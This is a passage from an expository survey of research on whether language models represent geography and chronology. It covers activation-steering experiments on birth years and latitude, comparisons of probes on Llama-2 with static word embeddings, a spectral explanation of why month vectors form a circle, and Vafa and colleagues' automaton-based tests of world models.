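Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses its spatial representation. They suggest that correcting the location helped so little because GPT-Neo was already close to the best it could do. But the edits away from the true location lowered accuracy by 49.59 points to nearly zero, so the model must have been getting about half the answers wrong before the edits. Giving it the right coordinates corrected almost none of those errors.

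The collapse is also hard to interpret. An edit towards the true location changes little once the probe's error is near zero, whereas an edit away from it can continue indefinitely. After 80 steps the vector may be far from anything the network normally computes, and the network might then fail at any task. The next-word experiment has no comparison with random edits of the same size, which would have helped. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical paper that uses this study as an example of the kind of intervention needed to address the question, also notes the asymmetry. The most telling test would have been to move Tokyo to Buenos Aires and check the model's own next word, but Chen and colleagues report that edit only for the classifier.

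### Changing a date

The evidence for dates is better. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama-2 for numbers, such as the year a person was born, and found the directions in activation space that varied most closely with its answers. They then pushed the activations along one direction by increasing amounts. Without an edit, the 13B model correctly gave 1902 as Karl Popper's year of birth. Pushing further and further along one of the directions changed its answer to 1929, 1957, 1968 and then 2012, and pushing the other way changed it to 1880.

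The rank correlation between the size of the edit and the model's answer was 0.84 for the year, measured across 100 people, and 0.55 for longitude. The edits also changed answers about other properties. In the 13B model the average correlation was 0.85 for the edited property and 0.58 for other properties, and in the 7B model it was 0.65 and 0.53. Some of this side effect is legitimate, since a person born later should also die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suspect that some directions stand for larger or smaller numbers in general. If so, an edit that has nothing to do with time could produce a later birth year.

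Modell's steering experiment is harder to explain that way, because its edits target particular years. For 1,400 songs, films and books, Modell added a multiple of φ(z) for a target year z at the last token of the title, and recorded how often the 7B model answered within two years of the target. The edits pulled the answers towards the target, but with only partial success. They worked best at layers 8 and 14, depending on the work's decade. The effect fell sharply after layer 15 and was absent from layer 20 onwards. Modell steered only dates, not places.

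In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) edited the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. When they moved the activations along the fitted curve from one day to another, the answer passed through the days between. When they moved the activations in a straight line, the answer jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any day. Experiments that edit activations in a straight line may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on a representation.

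Models don't seem to use a common timeline for every question about time. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts that change, where the right answer depends on a year in the prompt. When the subject's vector was copied from a run with one year into a run with a different year, four models shifted towards the answer for the first year. But the year's effect on the vector was largely specific to the subject, so it wasn't a general code for the year.

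### Before, farther north, how far

An edit that changes the year in a model's answer may have changed the date the model uses in its computation, or may only have made a different number more likely. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) shows that these effects can occur separately. The researchers trained a language model to write down a state after each of a series of moves, then edited its internal copy of one state. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits. A popular kind of steering vector also produced the desired next state in 64% of cases, but at most about 13% of the vector's energy (squared length) was in the part of the activations that held the state. An edit to a date or location should therefore be tested by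 checking whether the model uses the edited value in a further calculation.

In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024), El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B whether one person was born before another, whether one died before another, and whether one place lies farther north than another. They shifted the model's internal representation of the second name along the direction that best predicted its year or latitude, and left the first unchanged. For births and deaths, this changed the model's yes-or-no answer far more often than a shift in a random direction did. The edit worked only in about the first half of the layers.

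This comes closest to testing whether dates affect judgements of order, and the model passes for dates. However, the measure is loose because it counts every changed answer, even though making the second person younger should only ever change "no" to "yes". Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, found further support using dates given in the prompt. Their prompts said on what day each of three people did something and asked who was first. Adding noise to as few as two dimensions that encoded the date made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model less accurate, while adding it to random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. They also found that a sphere describes the arrangement of cities better than a flat map does, but they didn't test the effect of noise on cities.

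For latitude, El-Shangiti and colleagues found only a small difference between the chosen direction and a random one, but the model could hardly do the task to begin with. It correctly identified the more northern of two places only 56% of the time, against about 75% for births and deaths. With the best prompt, the model gave 72% of latitudes correctly to the degree, and the researchers built the comparisons from places it had got right. A probe also read latitude from the model with an R² above 0.8, so the model had the information but barely used it to compare places.

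A similar gap can appear with dates. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) found that the models it tested were quite good at dating events, but Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 were right only about half the time on which of two historical events came first.

Tests of direction and distance have mostly edited a model's representation of what the prompt describes, not its knowledge of real places. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) steered a model's answer about where one object was relative to another by adding a vector at the final token, just before the answer. This may have promoted a word such as "left" without changing where the model represented the object. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found that edits in middle layers shifted answers in spatial puzzles, but the representations were short-lived and differed between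 kinds of puzzle. For distance, *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) swapped activations in phrases like "two hundred miles from the city of". Disrupting the number seemed to leave the model with little more than the idea of "near". These results are preliminary, and the edit changed the stated distance, not the city's position.

Models also make errors of direction that could come from judging a city's position by its country's. In *GPSBench* (2026), models put Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, apparently because Canada is north of the United States. Portland is almost two degrees farther north, and the models got this right once the prompt included both cities' coordinates.

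## How much of that geography and chronology is already in word statistics?

Gurnee and Tegmark didn't compare their Llama-2 probes with probes on plain word statistics. The natural comparison is a static word embedding, which has no layers and gives a word the same vector in every sentence. If a probe can read a city's latitude from a static vector, reading it from a language model is weak evidence that the model has built a map.

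### Making a static embedding

The starting point is a table of how often words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, built one from English Wikipedia for the 25,000 commonest words. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of all counted pairs that consist of words i and j, and Pᵢ the overall share of word i. If words were scattered at random, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Each pair gets a score for its departure from chance:

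Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Two words that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts score 0. If they occur together twice as often, they score 1/1.5, or 0.67, and if they never do, they score −2. Unless the words occur together much more or less often than chance predicts, the score is close to log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), a standard measure of association.

Each word now has a row of 25,000 scores. An embedding compresses the row into a much shorter vector wᵢ, often of a few hundred numbers, chosen so that the product wᵢ·wⱼ is close to Mᵢⱼ for every pair. The solution uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector φ is a list with one number for each word, and multiplying it by M only rescales it, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue. The best short vectors keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues:

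wᵢ = (√λ₁ φ₁(i), √λ₂ φ₂(i), …)

Word2Vec, a popular embedding method from 2013, reaches nearly the same vectors by making small adjustments as it passes through a text.

Words with similar rows get similar vectors, even if they never occur together, and the names of neighbouring cities tend to have similar rows. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* gives the example of Copenhagen and Malmö, which are in different countries but often appear in the phrase "the bridge between Copenhagen and Malmö". Other cities are linked by a shared municipality, flood or building project. Each association reveals little about location, but a large body of text contains many of them.

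### Maps from newspapers

The idea is older than neural language models. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) tested whether "cities that are located together are debated together". They took samples of three to five million words from each of three American newspapers and used latent semantic analysis, an early embedding method, to compute a vector for each of 50 large US cities. They then arranged the cities on a plane so that those with similar vectors lay close together.

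One axis of this plane correlated with longitude at 0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper, and the other correlated with latitude at 0.32 to 0.44. When 28 students placed the cities on a blank sheet, their average placements correlated with the true coordinates at about 0.8. The newspaper maps are poor, and the method doesn't distinguish north from south. But it used no coordinates to arrange the cities, so the geometry can't have come from a probe's training labels.

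Newspaper stories often open with the name of a city and its state, which might explain the result. To check, Louwerse and Zwaan repeated the analysis on a trillion words from the web, counting only how often city names appeared within a few words of each other. The correlations were 0.36 and 0.32, no better than before, although the web corpus was about 250,000 times larger. Much of the geographic information seems to come from words that appear near both cities, since two cities are rarely mentioned together.

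In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard compared Word2Vec with the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on 3,527 cities. With a linear probe, the large version of BERT had an average error of 3,077 km and Word2Vec 3,447 km. With a small nonlinear probe, Word2Vec's error was lower, at 2,612 km against 3,315 km. GPT-2 did worst with both probes. The researchers concluded that the language models were not significantly better than Word2Vec overall.

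Gurnee and Tegmark attribute that result to the size of the models, the largest of which had 345 million parameters. Later models do contain more geographic information. *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023) prompted models for the coordinates of cities. With one prompt, the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters answered for 84% of cities, with an average error of 1,082 km, and the one with 13 billion answered for 89%, with an average error of 864 km. But size isn't the only factor. With the same prompt, OPT models of about the same sizes answered for only about a fifth of cities, with average errors of 3,085 km and 2,452 km, similar to the Word2Vec probe's.

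### The same lists with static vectors

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran the missing comparison with static word vectors. He used two of Gurnee and Tegmark's six lists, world places and historical figures, and kept their split into training and test names. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, taken from three public embeddings (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText).

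A linear probe on an average only gives every word a fixed latitude and averages the latitudes of the words in the name. Even so, it reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.88 and 0.79 for the smallest Llama-2. About a quarter of the names on the list include a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", which makes the task easier.

Barenholtz looked for ordinary words whose GloVe vectors are most similar to those of place names in one part of the world, to see what the probe could be using. The names of eastern places are closer to British spellings, such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of western places are closer to American universities, such as "purdue" and "baylor". "Madagascar" and "dengue" are closer to the names of southern places. Similarity to a single word can correlate with a coordinate at up to 0.45, although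 none of these words contains a coordinate.

Averages can't distinguish two people or places with the same name, so Barenholtz added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, an embedding that has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article as well as for each word. It computes an article's vector from the words around links to the article and the other articles it is linked with. These vectors are still static, but each represents one identified person or place. The table compares them with the language models Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have an article vector.

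| Vectors | Places, R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error (km) | Year of death, R² | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, average of words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
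| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Identifying which entity a name refers to closes most of the gap. For year of death, the difference in R² between the article vectors and Llama-2 is too small to distinguish from zero. For places, the article vectors match Pythia but not Llama-2.

Pythia has about the same R² for places as the article vectors but half the median error, so a similar R² doesn't mean that the two maps are equally good. R² depends on squared errors, so putting a few places on the wrong continent can lower it as much as moderate errors everywhere. The locations predicted from Pythia are probably close for most places and far off for some, whereas those predicted from the article vectors are moderately off across the whole map.

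Barenholtz also tested Llama-2's token vectors before the first layer processes them. A probe on the average of the vectors in each place name gave an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as the public embeddings, though on a slightly larger set of test places. The model's layers account for the rise to 0.88.

### Mostly the right country

What do the layers add? One possibility is a finer map, and another is a better guess at the country. To separate them, Barenholtz built a predictor that knows each place's true country and nothing else, and always answers with the average coordinates of that country's training places. These are the results for latitude:

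| Predictor | R² | Correlation within continents | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| true country only | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0 |

The last column compares each place's predicted and true latitudes after subtracting the averages for its country, so it measures only whether a probe puts northern places north of southern ones in the same country.

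The country-only predictor beats every probe because 96% of the variance in latitude lies between countries. Only 4% is left for differences within them, and a correlation of 0.35 accounts for 0.35² of that:

0.35² × 0.04 = 0.1225 × 0.04 ≈ 0.005

Llama-2's ordering of places within countries therefore accounts for about 0.5% of the total variance. Nearly all of its R² of 0.88 must come from putting places in or near the right country. When Barenholtz replaced each of the probe's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, which removes all ordering within countries, R² rose to 0.93.

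For dates, 99.6% of the variance lies between centuries, and Llama-2's correlation within centuries is only 0.12. This result is less damaging than the one for countries, because centuries fall in order on a timeline and countries have no such natural order. Knowing the right century for Dante or Cleopatra is enough to date them to within a few decades, on a list that covers nearly 3,000 years.

The correlation of 0.35 also understates how much geographic information Llama-2's activations contain. Ridge regression minimizes the squared error over the whole world, so the probe's weights mostly serve to tell countries apart. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from a place's country. As expected, this cut the R² for both coordinates to 0.01 or less. But a new probe trained on what was left ordered places within their countries with correlations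 of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

Some of that order is in the static vectors too. When Barenholtz also removed what GloVe could predict beyond the country, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing random directions with the same variance instead left them at 0.54 and 0.52. So Llama-2 has local geography that can't be predicted linearly from GloVe. These are the paper's strongest results against the idea that the model only sorts places by country.

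Gurnee and Tegmark's list of US places supports the same conclusion, since their probes reached an R² of 0.80 to 0.86 within a single country. Barenholtz didn't rerun that list, and it has a similar problem, because a probe could place each town at the middle of its state.

### Whole continents left out

If a model has its own coordinates, we might expect a probe that learns to convert them on some continents to work on another. Barenholtz tested this by holding out each of five continents in turn, and each of five periods of history.

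| Vectors | Continent held out, R² (latitude / longitude) | Period held out, R² |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −0.52 / −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | −0.40 / −0.94 | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | −0.03 / −0.68 | −0.27 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 / −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 / −0.64 | 0.19 |

On unseen continents, every representation does worse than guessing the average. When the Americas were held out, half of the Llama-2 probe's longitudes for American places were off by more than 152 degrees. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did better than chance on single held-out countries, but a held-out country usually has neighbours in the probe's training data, which a held-out continent may not have.

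This is a harsh test, because a probe trained without the Americas has seen almost no western longitudes and has to extrapolate far beyond its data. The periods are a fairer test, since three of the five have training data on both sides. The language models do a little better than guessing the average, and the static vectors do worse. The article vectors do worst of all, although they tied with Llama-2 on ordinary test names, so the two may encode dates differently.

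### Why the months form a circle

Barenholtz's comparison measures how much geography is in word statistics but doesn't explain why a weighted sum can recover it. Karkada and colleagues offer an explanation, which is easiest to follow for the months of the year. In both language models and static embeddings, the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order.

Their theory starts from a regularity in text. How often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January and February have about the same score as November and December. If the regularity is exact, the score for months i and j is c(d), where d is the number of months from i to j, wrapping around at 12 because January follows December. The order of the months doesn't matter, so c(d) = c(−d). The 12 × 12 matrix of scores is then circulant, which means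 that each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves. To check this, take a wave that goes through k full cycles in a year, with the value cos(30°·k·j) for month j. Multiplying it by the matrix gives, for month i, the sum over all twelve intervals d of

c(d) cos(30°k(i + d)) = c(d) [cos(30°ki) cos(30°kd) − sin(30°ki) sin(30°kd)]

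The sine terms cancel, because c is the same for d and −d while the sine changes sign. What remains is the original wave multiplied by a constant:

λₖ = Σ c(d) cos(30°kd)

The same holds for sine waves, with the same eigenvalue λₖ, so each number of cycles from one to five gives a pair of eigenvectors, a cosine and a sine.

Suppose, for illustration, that the score halves with each month of separation, so that c is 1, ½, ¼ and so on, down to 1/64 for months half a year apart. Then λ₁ is about 1.98, λ₂ 0.98 and λ₃ 0.61. (λ₀ belongs to a constant that moves all the months together, and it disappears when we subtract their average.) An embedding keeps the largest eigenvalues first, so the two leading coordinates of month j are proportional to

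(cos 30°j, sin 30°j)

These are twelve points on a circle, 30 degrees apart. The next pair goes around twice a year and bends the circle into a saddle, a shape researchers had already found in language models.

Real months come close to this. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the scores in 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average score for each interval between months predicted the scores of individual pairs with an R² of 0.87. In the resulting embedding, the median step from one month to the next was 31 degrees on the first circle and 66 on the second, compared with 30 and 60 in theory.

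The exceptions also have causes in the text. In Karkada and colleagues' static embedding, which gives each word the same vector in every context, "May" lies off the circle because it is also a verb. In the language model Gemma 2, "May" lies off the circle when given alone, but moves towards its proper place when the prompt begins "The month of the year is".

### Years, states and stars

Years don't wrap around, so their matrix isn't circulant, but the score for two years still depends mainly on the interval between them. Karkada and colleagues show that the eigenvectors are again waves, with frequencies that needn't be whole numbers, and that the years form an open curve instead of a closed loop. The measured curve has kinks at the years of the two world wars, which Wikipedia discusses far more than the surrounding years.

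A probe can read the year from this curve because a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. The slowest wave rises steadily over most of the range, so it puts the years in roughly the right order. Each faster wave brings the sum closer to the line. This could explain why Gurnee and Tegmark needed only a few principal components to get names roughly in order but many more to get a high R².

Sums of waves may also help explain the failures on held-out continents. A sum that follows a straight line over one stretch will generally depart from it elsewhere. A linear probe could therefore fail on an unseen continent even if the model had a regular map of the whole world, so the failures are only weak evidence that the model lacks one.

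For places, Karkada and colleagues assumed that the score of two US states falls off exponentially with the distance between their centres. The strongest eigenvectors should then vary slowly across the map, with one separating east from west, for instance. They found similar patterns in word embeddings, in a text-embedding model and in Gemma 2. The evidence is weaker than for months because states aren't evenly spaced, and because the researchers set the theory's two constants and judged the match by eye. For Gemma 2, they also left out the strongest pattern, which mainly separated states with two-token names from the rest.

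Storan and colleagues extended the theory to other symmetries. If the score for two stars depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the embedding should consist of spherical harmonics, the three-dimensional counterparts of waves on a circle. They found that pattern in five of the seven language models they examined, and a rough version in word vectors computed from just four astronomy books. Chords in Bach's chorales follow a similar rule, with major and minor chords on two interleaved circles.

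### Deleting every pair of months

The circle can form even without information from sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues set the score of every pair of months to 0, as if they occurred together only by chance. With vectors of 1,000 numbers for the 25,000 words, the months (leaving out May) still formed a circle in the right order.

The information had survived in other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" the other way round. To model this, suppose that each word i has its own peak time of year tᵢ, and that its frequency at time t is

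P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at 0 and averages to zero over the year. Suppose also that, once the time of year is fixed, words occur independently of each other. Multiplying the frequencies of two words and averaging over the year makes the single g terms vanish and leaves

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K is the average product of the two words' g terms. It depends only on the interval between the peaks, so the regularity that the theory began by assuming now follows from a hidden cause, the time of year. With N seasonal words, the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to N, while the months contribute only 144 entries to the matrix however large N is. Deleting those entries therefore hardly changes the leading eigenvectors.

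Karkada and colleagues confirmed this with much smaller tables. A table of the twelve months and ten seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but a table of the months and the number words "one" to "seventeen" was not.

In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020) found that traditional co-occurrence models needed place names to occur together to recover a map. Karkada and colleagues expect geography to be as robust as seasons, but their deletion test covered only months.

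### Is a map made of word statistics still a map?

Barenholtz contrasts word associations with an internal model of the world, as Gurnee and Tegmark did. The hidden-cause account makes that contrast less sharp. The associations form a circle because the seasons affect what people write about, and they contain a rough map because people write about places near each other in similar terms. A system that compresses text well will tend to recover the hidden cause, since one variable accounts for thousands of associations. On this view, any system trained on text would come to represent seasons and places through word statistics, and finding the same structure in a static embedding doesn't make it less of a representation.

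But accepting this weakens the requirement for having a map. A static embedding does no computation after training, so it can't use its map for anything. If it has a world model because a probe can read latitudes from it, then having a world model no longer implies anything about how a system works out its answers.

The comparison between the article vectors and a language model is also unequal. Barenholtz matched each place and person to the right article in advance, whereas Llama-2 has to identify them from the name. The list of places also comes from Wikipedia, and names with an article vector are easier for every method. The Llama-2 probe's R² for latitude was 0.89 on places with an article vector and 0.70 on the rest. Barenholtz acknowledges the unequal starting point and treats the article vectors as proof that fixed associations can carry this much information, but does not propose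 that a language model works the same way.

This affects whether Llama-2's map counts as "learned" by the definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who require that no equally simple function of the input yields it. They name Gurnee and Tegmark's result as a case that needs more work, because co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear model of geography. The averaged word vectors are direct evidence against the map being learned, since they depend only on the words in the name. The article vectors are weaker evidence, because identifying the place is part of what the network computes. If we compare Llama-2 with the word averages alone, a large part of its accuracy still counts as learned.

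A high R² on unseen names does not show that a model has a map that goes beyond word associations, because static word vectors pass the same test, with an R² as high as 0.79 for places and 0.80 for dates. This baseline does not explain Llama-2's smaller median error or its ordering of places within countries, but richer associations might. Barenholtz tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, so there is also no comparison with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, whose probes were the most accurate.

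The baseline is irrelevant to experiments that edit a model's activations, such as those that changed its answers about birth years. It also cannot explain the Othello board results, because a static embedding gives the token C4 the same vector in every game, even though the disc on C4 can change colour several times during a game.

Barenholtz recommends testing items whose described location or date differs from what the surrounding words suggest. One clean way to do this is to change only the word order. For example, one person might have been born in Oslo and live in Lima, while another was born in Lima and lives in Oslo. If the two descriptions use exactly the same words, their averaged word vectors are identical, so a static baseline must predict the same location for both people. If a probe could recover from a language model where each person lives now, it would be using information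 that the average doesn't contain.

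## How can a model's map be tested without looking inside it?

Probes and edits need access to a network's activations, and a researcher must choose in advance what to look for there. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that needs only a model's outputs. For different histories (lists of the tokens so far), the test compares the continuations the model allows with those the real world allows.

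### A street map as an automaton

The test applies to worlds that are deterministic finite automata. Such an automaton has a finite set of states, a starting state, and a table that gives exactly one next state for each state and token pair.

On a street map, each intersection is a state and the tokens are compass directions. If a street runs north from an intersection, the token N leads to the intersection at the other end. Otherwise, N leads to a reject state with no way out. A route is valid if it never enters the reject state. Vafa and colleagues' automaton for taxi rides in Manhattan also includes the destination, because a ride may end only there. Each state therefore pairs the taxi's current intersection with its destination. With 4,580 intersections, there are 4,580², or about 21 million, such states, plus one for finished rides. Othello is a finite automaton too, with a state for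 each combination of board and player to move.

Write L(q) for the set of valid continuations from state q, and Lᵐ(s) for the set that the model allows after history s. The model recovers the automaton if

Lᵐ(s) = L(q)

for every state q and every history s that leads to it. The continuations can have any length. A model fails if it allows one invalid continuation or rules out one valid one. This is stricter than soundness, the standard that Balogh and Jelasity applied to chess models, because a sound model needs only one legal reply in each position.

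### Why legal next moves are weak evidence

A model that allows exactly the right next tokens after every history has recovered the automaton, because a continuation is valid if each of its tokens is valid in turn. But a model that is almost perfect on next tokens may still be far from recovery, so a high score on the usual test, the legal-move rate, is not enough to show recovery.

Vafa and colleagues show this with a variant of Connect-4. The board has seven columns that hold n discs each. The players take turns dropping a disc into any column with space, and they carry on until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. Only a column's height affects whether a move there is legal, so the state is the number of discs in each column. Now take a model that ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. It goes wrong only when a column is full. Each column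 can hold anything from 0 to n discs, which makes (n + 1)⁷ states, and in n⁷ of them no column is full. When n is 1,000, the share of states in which every column is a legal move is

(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

The model has no information about the board, yet it is right in more than 99% of states. A high rate of legal moves is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks the board when illegal moves are hard to make. Legal play is better evidence in Othello, where an untrained network nearly always picks an illegal move.

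### States as sets of continuations

The alternative to checking single moves comes from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, proved in the late 1950s. Two histories are distinguishable if some continuation is valid after one but not the other, and histories that are not distinguishable belong to the same group. According to the theorem, a finite automaton can describe a set of valid sequences exactly when the number of groups is finite. The smallest such automaton has one state for each group.

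*Limitations of Finite Automata* (Poremba and Bun, 2026), a set of course notes, gives the example of binary numbers divisible by three. The histories 1 and 10 (one and two) are distinguishable because appending a 1 to each gives 11 (three), which is divisible by three, and 101 (five), which isn't. Only the remainder so far affects which further digits will make the number divisible by three, so three states are enough.

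By this definition, a state is only a record of what can still happen. This lets researchers test for states without looking inside the network, but it also limits what they can find. Nothing can follow a finished Othello game, so all finished boards are the same state, whoever won. Unlike a probe, a test based on continuations therefore can't check whether the network has the final colours right.

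A huge number of continuations can fail to distinguish two different states. Vafa and colleagues show two Connect-4 boards with the same legal next moves. The shortest continuation that distinguishes them has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves don't distinguish them. The Myhill-Nerode boundary from one state to another is the set of continuations that stay valid from both states until the last token, which is valid only from the first.

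### A case small enough to check by hand

A smaller version of the board has two columns with two slots each. The only disc is in column 2 in state A and in column 1 in state B.

| Next moves | Legal from A | Legal from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes |
| 11 | yes | no |
| 12 | yes | yes |
| 21 | yes | yes |
| 22 | no | yes |
| 121 | yes | no |
| 122 | no | yes |
| 211 | yes | no |
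| 212 | no | yes |

Both states allow either column next, so no test of single moves can tell them apart. The boundary from A to B is 11, 121 and 211. (112 is also legal only from A, but its first two moves have already separated the states.)

Vafa and colleagues score a model by comparing this true boundary with the model's own. Take a history s₁ that leads to state q₁ and a history s₂ that leads to q₂. Let D be the true boundary from q₁ to q₂, and Dᵐ the boundary implied by what the model allows after s₁ and s₂. Then

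boundary recall = |D ∩ (Lᵐ(s₁) \ Lᵐ(s₂))| / |D|

boundary precision = |Dᵐ ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |Dᵐ|

The bars mean the number of members in a set, and X \ Y means everything in X that isn't in Y. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model allows after s₁ and rules out after s₂. Precision is the share of the model's boundary that truly separates the two states.

On the small board, the history 2 leads to A and the history 1 leads to B. A model that allows every move finds none of the three boundary continuations, so its recall is 0. A second model uses only the last two moves and rules out a column if both were played there. After the history 1, it rules out 11, which would make three moves in a row in column 1, but it wrongly allows 121 and 211. After the history 2, it allows all three. It therefore finds only 11, and its recall is one third. Its precision is 1, because 11 is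 the only continuation in the model's boundary and it separates A from B.

### Distinction and compression

Distinction precision and recall are the averages of these two scores over randomly chosen pairs of different states. They test whether a model treats different situations differently.

Compression precision tests the opposite case, in which two histories lead to the same state. The true boundary is then empty, so recall is undefined and the numerator of precision is always 0. Vafa and colleagues set precision to 1 if the model's boundary is also empty. Otherwise precision is 0, even if the model's boundary contains only one continuation.

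On the small board, the histories 12 and 21 both leave one slot in each column. The model that looks at the last two moves rules out 22 after the first history but allows it after the second, so it fails the compression test. The model that allows everything passes every compression test because it treats all histories alike. Compression tests measure whether a model is consistent, not whether it is correct, so their results mean little without a distinction test.

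No one can check every continuation of a large model. To test compression, Vafa and colleagues sample 30 continuations from the model after one history and check whether the model also allows them after the other. More samples could only reveal more disagreements, so the measured score is an upper bound on the true score.

The all-or-nothing scoring is severe. Thirty continuations of 50 tokens contain 1,500 tokens. If each token had an independent 0.05% chance of causing a disagreement, a pair of histories would pass with probability 0.9995¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.47. A model that is consistent on 99.95% of tokens could therefore get a compression score near one half.

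### When does a model allow a move?

Language models give every token a nonzero probability, so strictly speaking they allow every continuation. Vafa and colleagues therefore count a token as allowed if its probability is above a threshold ε, which they set at 0.01, and a continuation as allowed if all its tokens are.

*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives a rationale for this cutoff, known as *epsilon sampling*. The paper treats a model's output as the true distribution mixed with a little smoothing, which spreads some probability over words that can't occur. If there is only a little smoothing, any word with a large probability must be possible, but a word with a small probability may be either impossible or just rare. The paper therefore recommends cutting a word only if its probability is also low relative to the rest of the distribution, which a fixed ε doesn't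 take into account.

The choice of ε makes a large difference. These are the scores of one model, trained on random routes through Manhattan:

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a high threshold, small differences in probability become disagreements. If the threshold is between 0.09 and 0.11, a street that gets a probability of 0.11 after one history and 0.09 after another counts as open after the first and closed after the second. With a very low threshold, the model allows almost everything, so it passes on compression but doesn't distinguish between states.

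Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model is incoherent at every threshold. None of the four rows is perfect, but the third is much closer to recovery than the second, so how far the model falls short depends on ε. The researchers also tried a rule that keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 99.9%. With this rule, the model scored 0.73 on compression and 1.00 on both measures of distinction.

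Balogh and Jelasity call the threshold "ad hoc" and avoid it by looking only at the move that the model picks, but this can't show whether the model would also accept the other legal moves. Laufer and Kleinberg, in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, compare probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. For a model to match an automaton under their definition, its probabilities must be similar after histories that reach the same state. After histories that reach different states, the probabilities must differ by at least some minimum amount on the continuations that the automaton treats differently. The result then doesn't depend on whether a probability is 0.011 or 0.009, though someone still has to choose how similar and how different the probabilities must be. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, supply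 some of the theory for such comparisons by extending the Myhill-Nerode grouping of histories from valid and invalid sequences to probability distributions.

### Which states and which histories?

The scores are averages, so they also depend on which cases are sampled. For the street map, Vafa and colleagues pick a current intersection and a destination at random, then walk backwards at random from the intersection to produce two histories of equal length. Beckmann and colleagues took 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the taxi's destination. The same model's compression score was 0.983 when the destination was one to four moves away and 0.167 when it was 61 to 99 moves away. Distant destinations lead to longer continuations, with more chances to disagree. A single compression score for this model therefore partly depends on how many distant destinations the sample contains.

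For Othello, the researchers simulate 1,000 random games and use boards that occur in at least two games. Random games rarely reach the same board after the first few moves, so the two histories mostly differ in their openings. The continuations still run to the end of the game.

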